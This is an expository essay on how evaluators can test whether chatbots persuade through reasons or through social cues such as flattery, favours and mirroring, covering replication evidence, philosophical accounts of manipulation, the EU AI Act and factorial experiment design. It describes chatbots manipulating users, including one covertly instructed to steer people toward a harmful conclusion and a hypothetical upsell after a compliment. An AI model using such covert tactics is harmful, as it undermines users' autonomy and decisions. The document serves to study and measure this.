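# Testing whether conversational AI persuades by argument or by triggering automatic social responses

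## What automatic social responses are and how strong the evidence for them is

Persuasion means changing what another person believes, feels or does through communication. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the middle of the twentieth century, first between people and later between people and machines. Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, now persuade people daily, because people ask them what to buy or whom to believe and then act on the answers. A chatbot can change someone's mind by giving reasons, or by triggering habits that people formed in dealing with one another, such as returning a favour or warming to someone who pays a compliment. To tell which of the two happened, an evaluator needs to know what these automatic responses are and how strong the evidence for them is.

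Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to check her letter to a landlord who has kept her deposit. The chatbot replies that the letter is unusually clear and that she has a talent for writing them. It then turns her notes into a table of dates and payments, which she did not ask for. Finally, it recommends a legal-help subscription at twelve dollars a month "because the plan covers deposit disputes." She signs up. She may have considered the plan and decided that it fitted her problem. She may have felt that she owed something for the table, trusted the chatbot more after the compliment, or noticed the word "because" and paid little attention to the reason that followed. The transcript does not show which of these led her to sign up, and several could be true at once.

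The compliment and the table are social cues, which are features of a message that signal a relationship or an attitude without adding a reason for the conclusion. The statement that the plan covers deposit disputes is argument content, which is the claims, evidence and reasoning offered for a conclusion, regardless of tone. The table is hard to classify because a good table is also some evidence that the chatbot is competent, and one school of theorists bases an objection on cases like this.

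### Four features that come apart

An automatic response, as the term is used here, has some or all of four features that the social psychologist John Bargh distinguished in 1994. The person may be unaware of what caused the response, and may not have intended to respond that way. The response may be efficient, meaning that it takes so little attention that it happens even while the person is busy with something else. It may also be hard to control, even after the person notices it.

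A process can be automatic in some ways but not others. When literate adults are asked to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, the word interferes, and they cannot stop it even though they know it is happening. An experienced driver sets out on purpose and can stop whenever she likes, but driving takes little of her attention. *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, retells an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that shows a third combination. Shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row on a table, and were four times as likely to give top marks to the last pair they examined as to the first. They were judging deliberately and paying attention to the task, but they were unaware that position had influenced them and were astonished when the researchers suggested it.

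Calling a response involuntary is not very informative unless we also specify in what respect and to what degree. This matters in practice because a notice that the assistant compliments everybody might help a user who had not realised that compliments affected her, but it would do much less for one who knew this and still felt unable to say no.

### The photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the experiment most often cited for mindless compliance. An experimenter sat near a copying machine at the City University of New York, waited until someone had put papers on it, and asked to go first. The 120 adults heard either the request alone, the request with a real reason (the experimenter was in a rush), or the request with an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), which added no information because that is what a copier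 is for. The researchers also varied the size of the favour, which counted as small when the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person and big when the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

When the favour was small, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues explained this with the idea of a script, a familiar sequence that people follow once they recognise its opening. Here the script would be roughly that people agree to a favour if the request includes anything in the position of a reason. When the favour was larger, the empty reason stopped helping, and the researchers inferred that the greater inconvenience had made people attend to what the experimenter was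 saying.

The well-known gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of only five people, with nine of fifteen agreeing in one group and fourteen of fifteen in the other. For the big favour, the advantage of giving a real reason fell short of conventional statistical significance. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. The paper's second experiment gave even less clear results. The researchers posted a pointless five-question survey to physicians and to people picked at random from the Manhattan telephone directory, with a covering note in either a familiar or a slightly unusual form. Among the physicians, 55% returned the survey with the familiar form and 32% with the unusual one. Among the others the pattern was reversed, at 20% and 37%. Langer and colleagues concluded that different kinds of people must have learned different scripts. That may well be right, and it would matter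 for chatbots, whose users vary a great deal in what they are used to, but the researchers arrived at this explanation only after seeing the result.

Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) tested the same kind of everyday request at copying machines and found that the quality of the reason mattered. Among 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, the unwilling-to-wait reason led fewer people to agree than Langer's own requests did, and neither study reproduced Langer's pattern.

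In Langer's defence, "I don't want to wait" is a rude and unusual thing to tell a stranger, and on Langer's account an unusual message makes people stop following a script. Listeners could therefore miss an empty reason but still notice an offensive one. That defence does not explain why the original pattern failed to replicate, though. People at the copier may also have taken "because" as a sign of need and let the person go ahead with a few pages as a sensible courtesy. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from mindlessness. For chatbots, which give reasons for nearly everything, the photocopier study provides a hypothesis worth testing, but little more.

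### The favour

Reciprocity is the felt obligation to return a favour, a concession or a disclosure. Dennis Regan ran the founding experiment in 1971. Students at the University of Warwick summarise it in Behaviour Change's *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (2015). Eighty-one men at Stanford each rated paintings with one other man, a confederate who was secretly working for the researcher. During a break, the confederate left the room. In one arm he returned with two bottles of Coke and gave one to the participant, and in another he returned with nothing. In a third arm, the experimenter brought both men a Coke. Afterwards, the confederate asked the participant to buy raffle tickets in aid of a new gym at his old school.

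Participants bought 1.73 tickets on average after the confederate gave them a Coke and 0.92 after no Coke. Those given a Coke by the experimenter bought only 1.08, though they should have bought as many as the first group if a free drink simply put men in a generous mood. Regan also varied how likeable the confederate was by having participants overhear him take a phone call either pleasantly or rudely. The pleasant confederate sold somewhat more tickets, but the difference was not significant, so feeling indebted to him seems to have mattered more than liking him.

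Later studies have supported this effect. In *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) did a small favour for some of 166 students and then made a request. They told some students that the favour-doer would learn their answer and others that he would not. The favour raised compliance in both conditions, and compliance was higher overall when the favour-doer would know. Jerry Burger and colleagues likewise found in 2009 that people return favours even when nobody will find out. They had reported in 1997 that the effect of a favour fades with time, and other researchers estimated that it lasts no more than a few hours. Concessions have a related effect. Robert Cialdini showed in 1975 that people agree more often to a modest request after refusing a large one, and a replication on another continent some 45 years later found similar rates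 of agreement.

Why favors increase compliance is less certain. Experimenters in the French town of Lorient offered some passersby a piece of chocolate cake, then asked them to keep an eye on some bags. When the request came from the woman who had given them cake, 37 of 40 people agreed, compared with 13 of 40 who got no cake. But 28 of 40 agreed when the request came from a second woman with no visible connection to the cake. Their agreement could reflect a general sense of obligation or simply a good mood, which Regan's third condition was supposed to have ruled out. Dariusz Dolinski, who has spent his career on such experiments, says in *Techniques of Social Influence* (2016) that researchers have reached no consensus on why particular techniques work.

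This evidence doesn't show that returning a favour is automatic in most of Bargh's senses. A man who buys a raffle ticket because someone has just given him a Coke can probably say that this is why he bought it. He may buy it deliberately, to avoid looking mean, and the gap between public and private compliance suggests that appearances play a part. Poor control is the plausible feature of automaticity here, because he would rather not buy the ticket but finds refusing unpleasant. Whether software can produce the same discomfort is an open question, since refusing a chatbot doesn't harm anyone's reputation.

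### Imitation

In 1999, Chartrand and Bargh published two findings about imitation that later writers often conflate. The first is that people copy the mannerisms of those around them without meaning to. The second is that people like a partner more when that partner has copied them. Only the second could help a chatbot persuade by mirroring, which means matching a user's wording, message length, register or mood.

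In the experiment on liking, a participant and a confederate talked about photographs for about fifteen minutes. The confederate either copied the participant's posture and gestures or kept a neutral posture. Participants who were copied rated the confederate's likeability at 6.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 in the other group, and thought the conversation had gone more smoothly. Almost nobody noticed the copying, so the effect, if it is real, plausibly occurs without awareness, which is one feature of an automatic response.

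Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023), in *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, explain why it is hard to test whether copying people's movements makes them like the copier more. The confederate has to know whether to copy, so he can't be blind to the condition, and his smiles and tone of voice may change along with his posture. The comparison group is also a problem. A partner who sits rigidly still for a quarter of an hour seems odd, so the experiment may be measuring dislike of stiffness. Some experimenters have found that responding to a person's movements with a different limb raises liking about as much as copying does, while others have found that copying beats every control they tried. *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research* (2025) describes an experiment that used four control groups because hardly anyone had checked whether the choice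 of control drives the results.

Nico Förster and colleagues ran a direct replication of the first of the two findings, the tendency to copy others. According to *The chameleon effect*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, their participants copied smiling but not foot shaking or face rubbing, the mannerisms that made the original famous. The atlas lists no direct replication of the liking experiment. Many later experiments, including some in shops and job interviews, broadly resemble it, but in *Possibilities of imitation*, a review of what makes people imitate more or less, Oomen and Genschow judge the evidence for most such factors mixed or preliminary.

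*The spillover effect of mimicry* reports two field experiments with 460 people in which the experimenter copied participants' words instead of their gestures, and those participants then behaved more helpfully towards someone else. This is the closest equivalent in the older research to a chatbot's mirroring. Wicher and colleagues add that mimicry appears to work best in moderation, and that people turn against the copier if the copying is excessive or they notice it. A chatbot that repeats a user's phrases too faithfully could therefore become less persuasive. Software does remove the worst flaw in the original design, which is that no actor can hold nearly the same conversation with and without mirroring. A researcher can have the same system do this by switching mirroring on or off.

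Another reason for caution is that related findings have failed to replicate. Bargh and Chartrand, in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being*, argued that conscious control is so limited that most moment-to-moment mental life must run without it. They drew partly on priming experiments, in which a trivial stimulus was supposed to alter behaviour unnoticed. In one, words about old age reportedly made students walk more slowly, but that result failed to replicate. Daniel Kahneman, who had praised it in a best-selling book, warned the field in 2012 of a looming "train wreck", and ten years later he considered the field effectively dead, according to the British Psychological Society's *‘I am certain psychology will see many more train wrecks’*. The claim that holding something warm makes people judge others as warmer has also fared badly. FORRT's *Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal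 Warmth* lists two failed replications, one of them with 861 participants across three laboratories. These failures do not refute reciprocity, because a favour or a compliment, unlike a warm cup, is a social act addressed to a person. They do show that an experiment with a few dozen students is weak evidence, even if it is famous.

### Two routes, or one

Two theories from the 1980s concern when people examine reasons and when they rely on something easier. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message take the central route and weigh its arguments. People who lack either the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and go by surface cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. Shelly Chaiken's Heuristic-Systematic Model similarly distinguishes careful processing from the use of heuristics, which are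 rules of thumb, such as "experts can be trusted", that people use in place of examining the reasons. Chaiken expressly allowed both kinds of processing to run at the same time, as *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) points out. In both models, attitudes that people form without careful processing tend to be less stable.

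The testable prediction is that cues should matter most when attention or motivation is low, and argument quality should matter most when it is high. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested this in 1981 with a proposal that university seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam. Some students heard that the exam might take effect the following year, which would affect them, and others heard that it might take effect in ten years. The arguments were strong or weak, and they came from either an expert commission or a high-school class. Students whom the exam would affect responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

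In a 1984 follow-up, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments as well as their quality. When the issue did not affect readers personally, more arguments produced more agreement, even if the arguments were poor. The readers were using the heuristic that many arguments mean a strong case. A message made up entirely of arguments can therefore persuade through the number of arguments alone. So even solid evidence that chatbots persuade through information does not establish whether people examined that information.

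Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson objected in 1999 that there is only one process. In their "unimodel", a person always reasons from evidence to a conclusion using some background belief. "The speaker is an expert, and experts are usually right" has the same form as "the exam raises graduates' salaries, and higher salaries are good". They argued that earlier experimenters had mistaken a difference in difficulty for two separate routes. In the standard experiments, the cue was short and came first, while the arguments were long and came later, so tired or indifferent people used the cue. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the speaker long and laborious, it influenced people who were motivated to work through it.

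Petty and two colleagues replied in the same year that their model had never tied a given piece of information to a given route. A speaker's expertise can act as a quick cue, a real argument, or a reason to pay closer attention, depending on the circumstances. They added that distinguishing kinds of persuasion is useful because it predicts which attitudes will last. The reply is fair, but if the same feature can play several roles, almost any result fits the model after the fact unless the researcher has said in advance which role to expect.

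Despite their dispute, both camps expect distracted or indifferent people to rely more on whatever is easiest to use. The objection is strong in the case of the deposit letter. If the woman reasoned that the chatbot had just made an excellent table and was probably competent about tenants' problems too, she treated the favour as evidence. That may be a poor inference, but it differs from feeling that she owed the chatbot her agreement.

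### Computers as social actors

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that machines trigger the same social habits as people do. In their best-known demonstration, Nass and colleagues asked participants to rate a computer's performance after a session with it. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used another computer or a paper form, much as people soften a criticism when they make it to someone's face. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) notes that participants in these studies behaved socially while explicitly denying that computers warranted it, and reads this as a sign of automatic responding. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues, 2022) summarises Nass and Youngme Moon's explanation as overlearning,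 meaning that people have practised the rules of courtesy for so long that they apply them even where the reasons for them no longer hold. The participants' denials are weaker evidence of automatic responding than they seem, because someone can be polite to a machine deliberately and prefer not to admit it to a researcher.

In 1997, B. J. Fogg and Nass tested flattery in an experiment in which 41 people played a guessing game with a computer. One group received praise that they believed reflected their performance. A second group received the same sort of praise but knew it had nothing to do with how well they played. A third got neutral feedback. The second group felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did, and their responses on these measures were similar to those of the group who thought their praise was sincere. The study left open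 whether this response was mindless, which later experimenters tested directly. It also measured only the moods and opinions that participants reported, not whether they would take the computer's advice. In a companion study, Fogg and Nass measured behaviour and found that people put more effort into a tedious task for a computer that had just helped them than others did for a different machine.

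Replications have had mixed results. Daniel Johnson and colleagues repeated the flattery design in 2004 with 158 students in Queensland and found the effect only among those with a lot of computer experience. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023 and found that present-day participants no longer treat desktop computers as social partners. She suggested that the original effect occurs with technology that is still new to people. The two results conflict, since familiarity strengthened the social response in the first study and seems to have eliminated it in the second. We can't predict from them how people respond to chatbots, which are new but already routine for many users, and far better at conversation than anything Nass used. Fabes and colleagues also point out that the classic experiments used simple programs in a single sitting, while many current chatbots keep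 a memory of the user between conversations.

Some evidence suggests that the human pattern does not simply carry over to AI. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between two people, scoring how closely each turn resembled the one before it in vocabulary, style, politeness and mood. Hedges, apologies and other softening language were associated with more convergence in the next turn between people, but with less when they came from ChatGPT. They also cite work in which people's politeness declined faster over conversations with AI than over conversations with other people. This evidence is correlational, and the two sets of conversations differ: the people talking to each other were equals with a shared topic, while the ChatGPT users mostly wanted something done. Similar wording also does not necessarily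 mean agreement. Still, the reversal is a reason for concern about applying effect sizes from studies of human conversation to AI.

### What an evaluator may take for granted

An evaluator can reasonably assume three things. People are often poor judges of what influenced them, so a user's own account of why she agreed is not enough evidence. When one person does another a favour, the recipient is more likely to comply with a request for a while, though probably for no more than a few hours, and a chatbot that does a favour and makes a recommendation in the same conversation usually does both well within that time. Inattentive people rely on whatever is easy to use, which may be a friendly tone or the sheer length of a list of arguments.

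Evaluators cannot assume that a cue works when a chatbot produces it, or that it works in the expected direction. Flattery might raise a user's opinion of the system without changing her choices, and mirroring might backfire if she notices it. Effects may also differ between new and long-term users. Only experiments that vary one cue at a time with actual chatbots can settle these questions. Even a clear effect would not show that the response is automatic. The best-supported effect in this literature is that people return favours, and they may also do that knowingly and on purpose. Anyone who calls a response automatic has to say which of the four features of automaticity they mean and give evidence for that feature.

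A compliment in a transcript could have influenced the user, but the evaluator still has to show that it did. In the case of the deposit letter, that would take a second group of tenants with the same dispute, who get the same sentence about what the plan covers but neither the compliment nor the favour of the table. If they sign up just as often, the compliment and the favour had no effect on sign-ups on average.

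## Deciding what counts as influence through reasons

Comparing the two groups of tenants would show whether the compliment and the table changed the number of sign-ups. Suppose they made no difference, and people signed up because of the sentence about deposit disputes. They might have signed up just as often if that sentence had given a bad reason or had only sounded like a reason, so the evaluator would still have to decide whether the chatbot had persuaded them with a reason. The evaluator has to choose a definition of influence through reasons before measuring anything, because different definitions require different experiments and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same conversation.

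Influence through reasons has three plausible definitions, which we can call the content, quality and endorsement criteria. Under the content criterion, a message influences people through reasons if it contains reasons for its conclusion. Under the quality criterion, it does if people respond more to good reasons than to bad ones. Under the endorsement criterion, it does if people would still accept the influence after learning how it worked.

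### Testing the three criteria

The content criterion is the easiest to apply, since an evaluator needs only the transcript. However, a message can meet it without persuading anybody by reasons. The request at the photocopier contained a "because" but no real reason, and a long list of poor arguments can sway readers who have nothing at stake. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes manipulators as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Requiring the reasons to be true and relevant would exclude the manipulation Mills describes, but not a set of true statements chosen because they all favour one side, or an argument that the listener cannot follow. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies sound reasons in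 unintelligible terminology as "manipulation masked as rational persuasion".

Testing the quality criterion requires an experiment. Half of the tenants might read that the legal-help plan covers deposit disputes, and the other half that it covers garden boundary disputes, which is no use to someone renting a flat. If both groups signed up at the same rate, the quality of the reason made no difference, even if the sentence about deposits looks sensible in the transcript. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman used this logic in their exam experiment. Some philosophers define manipulation similarly. The Stanford entry quotes Moti Gorin's view that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and Massimo Renzo's view that it interferes with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons she has.

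The test can't judge a single conversation, because each person reads only one version and the result describes a group. Somebody also has to grade the reasons, and "reason" has several meanings, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises to accounts like Gorin's and Renzo's. An argument may be good given the facts, good given what the listener believes, or good for the listener's welfare. A tenant who wrongly believes that her landlord owes her interest may respond sensibly to an argument that rests on this mistake. Evaluators can limit the problem by fixing the standard in advance and using arguments that are clearly strong or clearly weak in all of these senses. It is harder to remove the problem that people can respond only to the reasons they have seen, so those who carefully weigh a slanted selection pass the test and are still misled.

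The endorsement criterion leaves the judgement to the person affected. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing it. They instructed a chatbot to steer users towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda, then had 488 people ask it for advice. For about half of them, the interface showed a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic, and users could click to see how the tactic worked and which hidden incentive it might serve. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw these notices moved an average of 3.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion, compared with 15.3 points for those who did not.

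Most of the influence disappeared when people learned about it as it happened, which suggests that they did not endorse it. However, besides reading about the tactics, people also learned from the notices that their adviser had a hidden agenda, which is a good reason to discount everything it recommends, including its sound arguments. The people without notices rated the advice less favourably after learning the truth in a debriefing. Smith and colleagues did not ask them to rate the belief itself again, so we don't know how much of the 15.3 points they would have taken back.

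People can also judge how they came to a decision only as well as they understand it. The shoppers who favoured the last pair of stockings were astonished at the suggestion that position had affected them. Someone who rejects an accurate explanation of her choice cannot tell us whether she would have accepted the influence. She may also approve of the result without approving of the method. In an example from the Stanford entry, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers for her. The student may be grateful and still think the teacher should have just told her about the careers.

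The quality criterion is the best basis for saying that a chatbot influenced people through reasons, because an experiment can show the claim to be false. Evaluators can read a transcript to see which reasons the chatbot gave, and they can ask users whether they object to what happened, but neither method shows whether better or worse reasons would have changed the outcome.

### Hidden influence and induced mistakes

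Influence can fail the quality criterion without being manipulation. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer little evidence of what he is like on other days, but, as the Stanford entry points out, it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what else influence must involve to count as manipulation.

One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason because people can't weigh an influence they don't notice. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. A chatbot's compliment may fit this definition, because a user who sees the compliment may still not notice its effect on their trust.

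The main objection to the hidden-influence view is that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to log off, for example, hides very little. Defenders of the view answer that someone who knows that another party is using her guilt to influence her can treat this as one more consideration. If she gives in, either she could not resist, which makes it coercion, or she could have resisted and bad reasons persuaded her. This reply is consistent, but it excludes several of the tactics that people would name first as examples of manipulation.

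In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) observed that people who would never steal from or assault anyone still manipulate their friends and relatives. According to the Stanford entry, he argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. On this account, a guilt trip is manipulative if the guilt is excessive, whether or not the person realises what is happening.

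Nagging and charm are the difficult cases for Noggle's account of manipulation, because they need not create any faulty mental state. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging is right that this will stop it. Noggle now argues that pressure is manipulative when it works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is another kind of mistake. But the parent may have decided that peace is worth the price of a phone, in which case it's unclear what the mistake was.

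Chatbots also make it harder to decide whose standard of fault applies. Some philosophers in this camp, including Mills, hold that the manipulator must regard the reasons as bad. There is no agreed way to establish what a chatbot regards as a bad reason, so evaluators do better with the version that requires the belief or emotion to be faulty in fact. Michael Klenk avoids the problem differently, by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reasons to the target. A company that trained a chatbot to be agreeable because users rate agreeable chatbots highly, and never checked whether the agreement informed anyone, would fit this description well.

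### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, avoid the question of intention by defining kinds of output. An output is rational persuasion if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulation if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. The definition of rational persuasion is close to the content criterion. The last condition on manipulation is closer to the quality criterion because it concerns how well people can reason.

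They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and also shame a client about his body. Rapport also makes the distinction hard to draw, because people who trust a chatbot may be both more open to its good arguments and easier to manipulate.

Their other distinction, between process harm and outcome harm, is easier to apply. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning from the way someone influenced her, and outcome harm is damage from what she then believes or does. Manipulation causes process harm even if nothing bad follows. Rational persuasion doesn't, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone persuaded by good reasons to eat a healthier diet may go on to develop an eating disorder. We therefore can't tell whether a chatbot manipulated a user just from whether she made a good decision.

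Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured proxies for process harm and outcome harm separately in nine studies with 10,101 people. The first proxy, propensity, is how often a model used manipulative cues. The second, efficacy, is how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with those of people who read information cards instead. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. Akbulut and colleagues call the second measure "persuasive" efficacy because the change may have come from manipulative cues, good arguments or both. A large effect on this measure doesn't satisfy any of the three criteria by itself.

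European law sets conditions on both the method and the outcome. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The prohibition applies only if the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be likely to. These last three conditions were already in the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues reproduce, in nearly the same words.

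The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains. Under the guidelines, a practice is banned only if it meets all the conditions, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate.

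Article 5 comes closest to the quality criterion, because a person who can make an informed decision would decide differently if the information changed. Its reference to a person's consciousness also recalls the hidden-influence view. Akbulut and colleagues read the article as defining manipulation primarily through harmful outcomes. I think this understates its conditions on technique, but they are right that the ban does not cover manipulation that is unlikely to do significant harm. Twelve dollars a month is probably not significant harm, so the compliment in the deposit letter would probably be lawful even if an experiment showed that it produced most of the sign-ups.

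Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September of that year. These levels are thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can manipulate people well enough to change their views and actions consistently and substantially in certain high-stakes situations, and if additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected as a result. The framework describes the level as exploratory and notes that it may change greatly.

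Apart from the word "manipulative", this threshold concerns only how much people change and how much harm follows. A model that changed just as many minds with accurate arguments would produce the same measured effect. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, explains that the company distinguishes between using facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest and exploiting their vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. DeepMind's researchers look for this kind of manipulation by counting tactics in transcripts. The threshold therefore comes closest to the content criterion, but only because of the research behind it.

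### Hard cases

To run an experiment, an evaluator has to sort the features of a message into argument content and social cues, but several common features are hard to classify.

Warmth between people can be evidence of goodwill, since people tend to be warmer towards those they wish well. A chatbot's warmth is evidence that its advice is good for the user only if warmth is more common with good advice than with bad. If the chatbot is just as warm when recommending a useless plan, a user who reasons carefully from what warmth usually means still learns nothing about the plan. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so displays of rapport always carry a risk of deception. An evaluator can check whether warmth and good advice go together in the transcripts without deciding whether that argument is right.

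Deference to an expert can be rational even though it appears to fail the quality criterion. A patient who trusts her doctor will take the tablets whether or not the doctor explains them well, because she is relying on the doctor's competence. The experiment should therefore vary the chatbot's competence. If people who have seen it make repeated mistakes about tenancy law trust it as much as people who have seen it get everything right, they aren't responding to expertise. A claim to expertise is argument content, so the evaluator can mark it as false if it is.

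Emotional appeals often state relevant facts. A chatbot that tells a tenant she will lose her claim if she misses Friday's deadline may frighten her, and if the deadline is real, her fear is warranted. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion can be part of rational deliberation. To apply Noggle's standard that an emotion should suit the situation, the evaluator can write one version that states the deadline plainly and another that adds alarm, then ask readers how likely they think they are to lose the claim. If only the alarmed readers overestimate the risk, the alarm misled them. If both groups are accurate but the alarmed readers act sooner, the case is less clear, since the alarm may just have helped them do what they already thought they should.

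El-Sayed and colleagues use "flattery" to mean insincere praise, so a true compliment is not flattery, but it can still be a social cue. When the chatbot recommends the subscription, its remark that the woman's letter is clear gives her no reason to buy legal help, and if anything gives her a reason not to. If the chatbot had instead concluded that she could argue the case without a lawyer, the same remark would have been argument content. Evaluators therefore have to identify the chatbot's conclusion before they label its remarks.

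Gerd Gigerenzer, whom El-Sayed and colleagues cite, argues that under uncertainty, simple rules grounded in experience often lead to better decisions than complex analysis. For example, choosing the plan that most people in the same position choose is sensible if those people compared the plans, but not if the chatbot steered them all to the same plan and now mentions how popular it is. The user follows the same rule in both cases and can't tell them apart, so the evaluator has to ask how reliable the rule is where the chatbot invites people to use it. The same applies to the rule that many arguments mean a strong case, since a chatbot can easily produce many arguments for either side.

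Careful people will disagree about such labels. When two members of Smith's team independently labelled the manipulation in 100 chatbot replies, their agreement was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It's sensible to write down the labelling decisions before seeing any results, and to report the analysis with the disputed features labelled both ways.

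### Cue effect, argument effect and interaction

Once the labels are fixed, four averages describe the results of the simplest experiment. Let *a* be 1 if the message includes the argument content and 0 if not, and let *s* be 1 if it includes the social cue and 0 if not. Y(*a*,*s*) is the mean change in belief or behaviour among people who received that combination.

| | No cue (*s* = 0) | Cue (*s* = 1) |
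|---|---|---|
| No argument (*a* = 0) | Y(0,0) | Y(0,1) |
| Argument (*a* = 1) | Y(1,0) | Y(1,1) |

Y(0,0) need not be zero, because people often give a slightly different answer when a researcher asks them the same question twice. The cue effect is the difference that the cue makes while the argument content stays the same, and the argument effect is the reverse:

C(*a*) = Y(*a*,1) − Y(*a*,0)

A(*s*) = Y(1,*s*) − Y(0,*s*)

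There are two cue effects, C(0) without the arguments and C(1) with them, and likewise two argument effects. The interaction is the amount by which they differ:

I = C(1) − C(0) = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = A(1) − A(0)

If the interaction is zero, the cue adds the same amount whether or not the arguments are there. If it is positive, the cue and the arguments make each other more effective, as might happen if friendliness encourages people to read the arguments. If it is negative, they make each other less effective.

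The choice of criterion determines what *a* = 0 should stand for. Comparing arguments with no arguments shows only whether the presence of arguments matters. To test the quality criterion, *a* = 0 must mean weak arguments and *a* = 1 strong ones. A(*s*) then measures how far people distinguish good reasons from bad, and the interaction measures how the cue changes this. If flattery makes people accept weak arguments almost as readily as strong ones, A(1) is smaller than A(0) and the interaction is negative. The interaction can also be negative because strong arguments already persuade nearly everybody, which leaves flattery little room to add to their effect.

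Readers of such a study will want to know what percentage of the change was due to argument. When there is an interaction, that question has no unique answer. The total effect of arguments and cue together is T = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), and we can split it up in two ways. Adding the arguments first and then the cue gives

T = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] = A(0) + C(1)

Adding the cue first and then the arguments gives

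T = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = C(0) + A(1)

Both equations are exact. The share due to argument is A(0)/T in one and A(1)/T in the other. These shares differ by I/T, so they agree only if the interaction is zero. Suppose friendliness does nothing alone but gets more people to read the arguments, so that C(0) = 0 and C(1) is positive. The arguments then account for 100% of the total if we add friendliness first, but for less if we add the arguments first, with friendliness accounting for the rest. The data give no reason to prefer either order.

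Averaging the two answers credits the arguments with A(0) + I/2, which splits the interaction equally between the arguments and the cue. The equal split is a convention, and any other split would also add up to 100%. The percentage can mislead even without an interaction. If the cue reduces persuasion but the arguments increase it enough to keep the total effect positive, the arguments account for more than 100% of that total.

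Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. Suppose the cue doubles the share of people who sign up, both with and without the arguments. The cue then adds more percentage points where the share was higher to begin with, so there is an interaction in percentage points. There is none on a logarithmic scale, where doubling always adds the same amount. Evaluators should choose the scale in advance and report all four averages so that readers can calculate the interaction on either scale.

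## Recording which social cues a model uses and when

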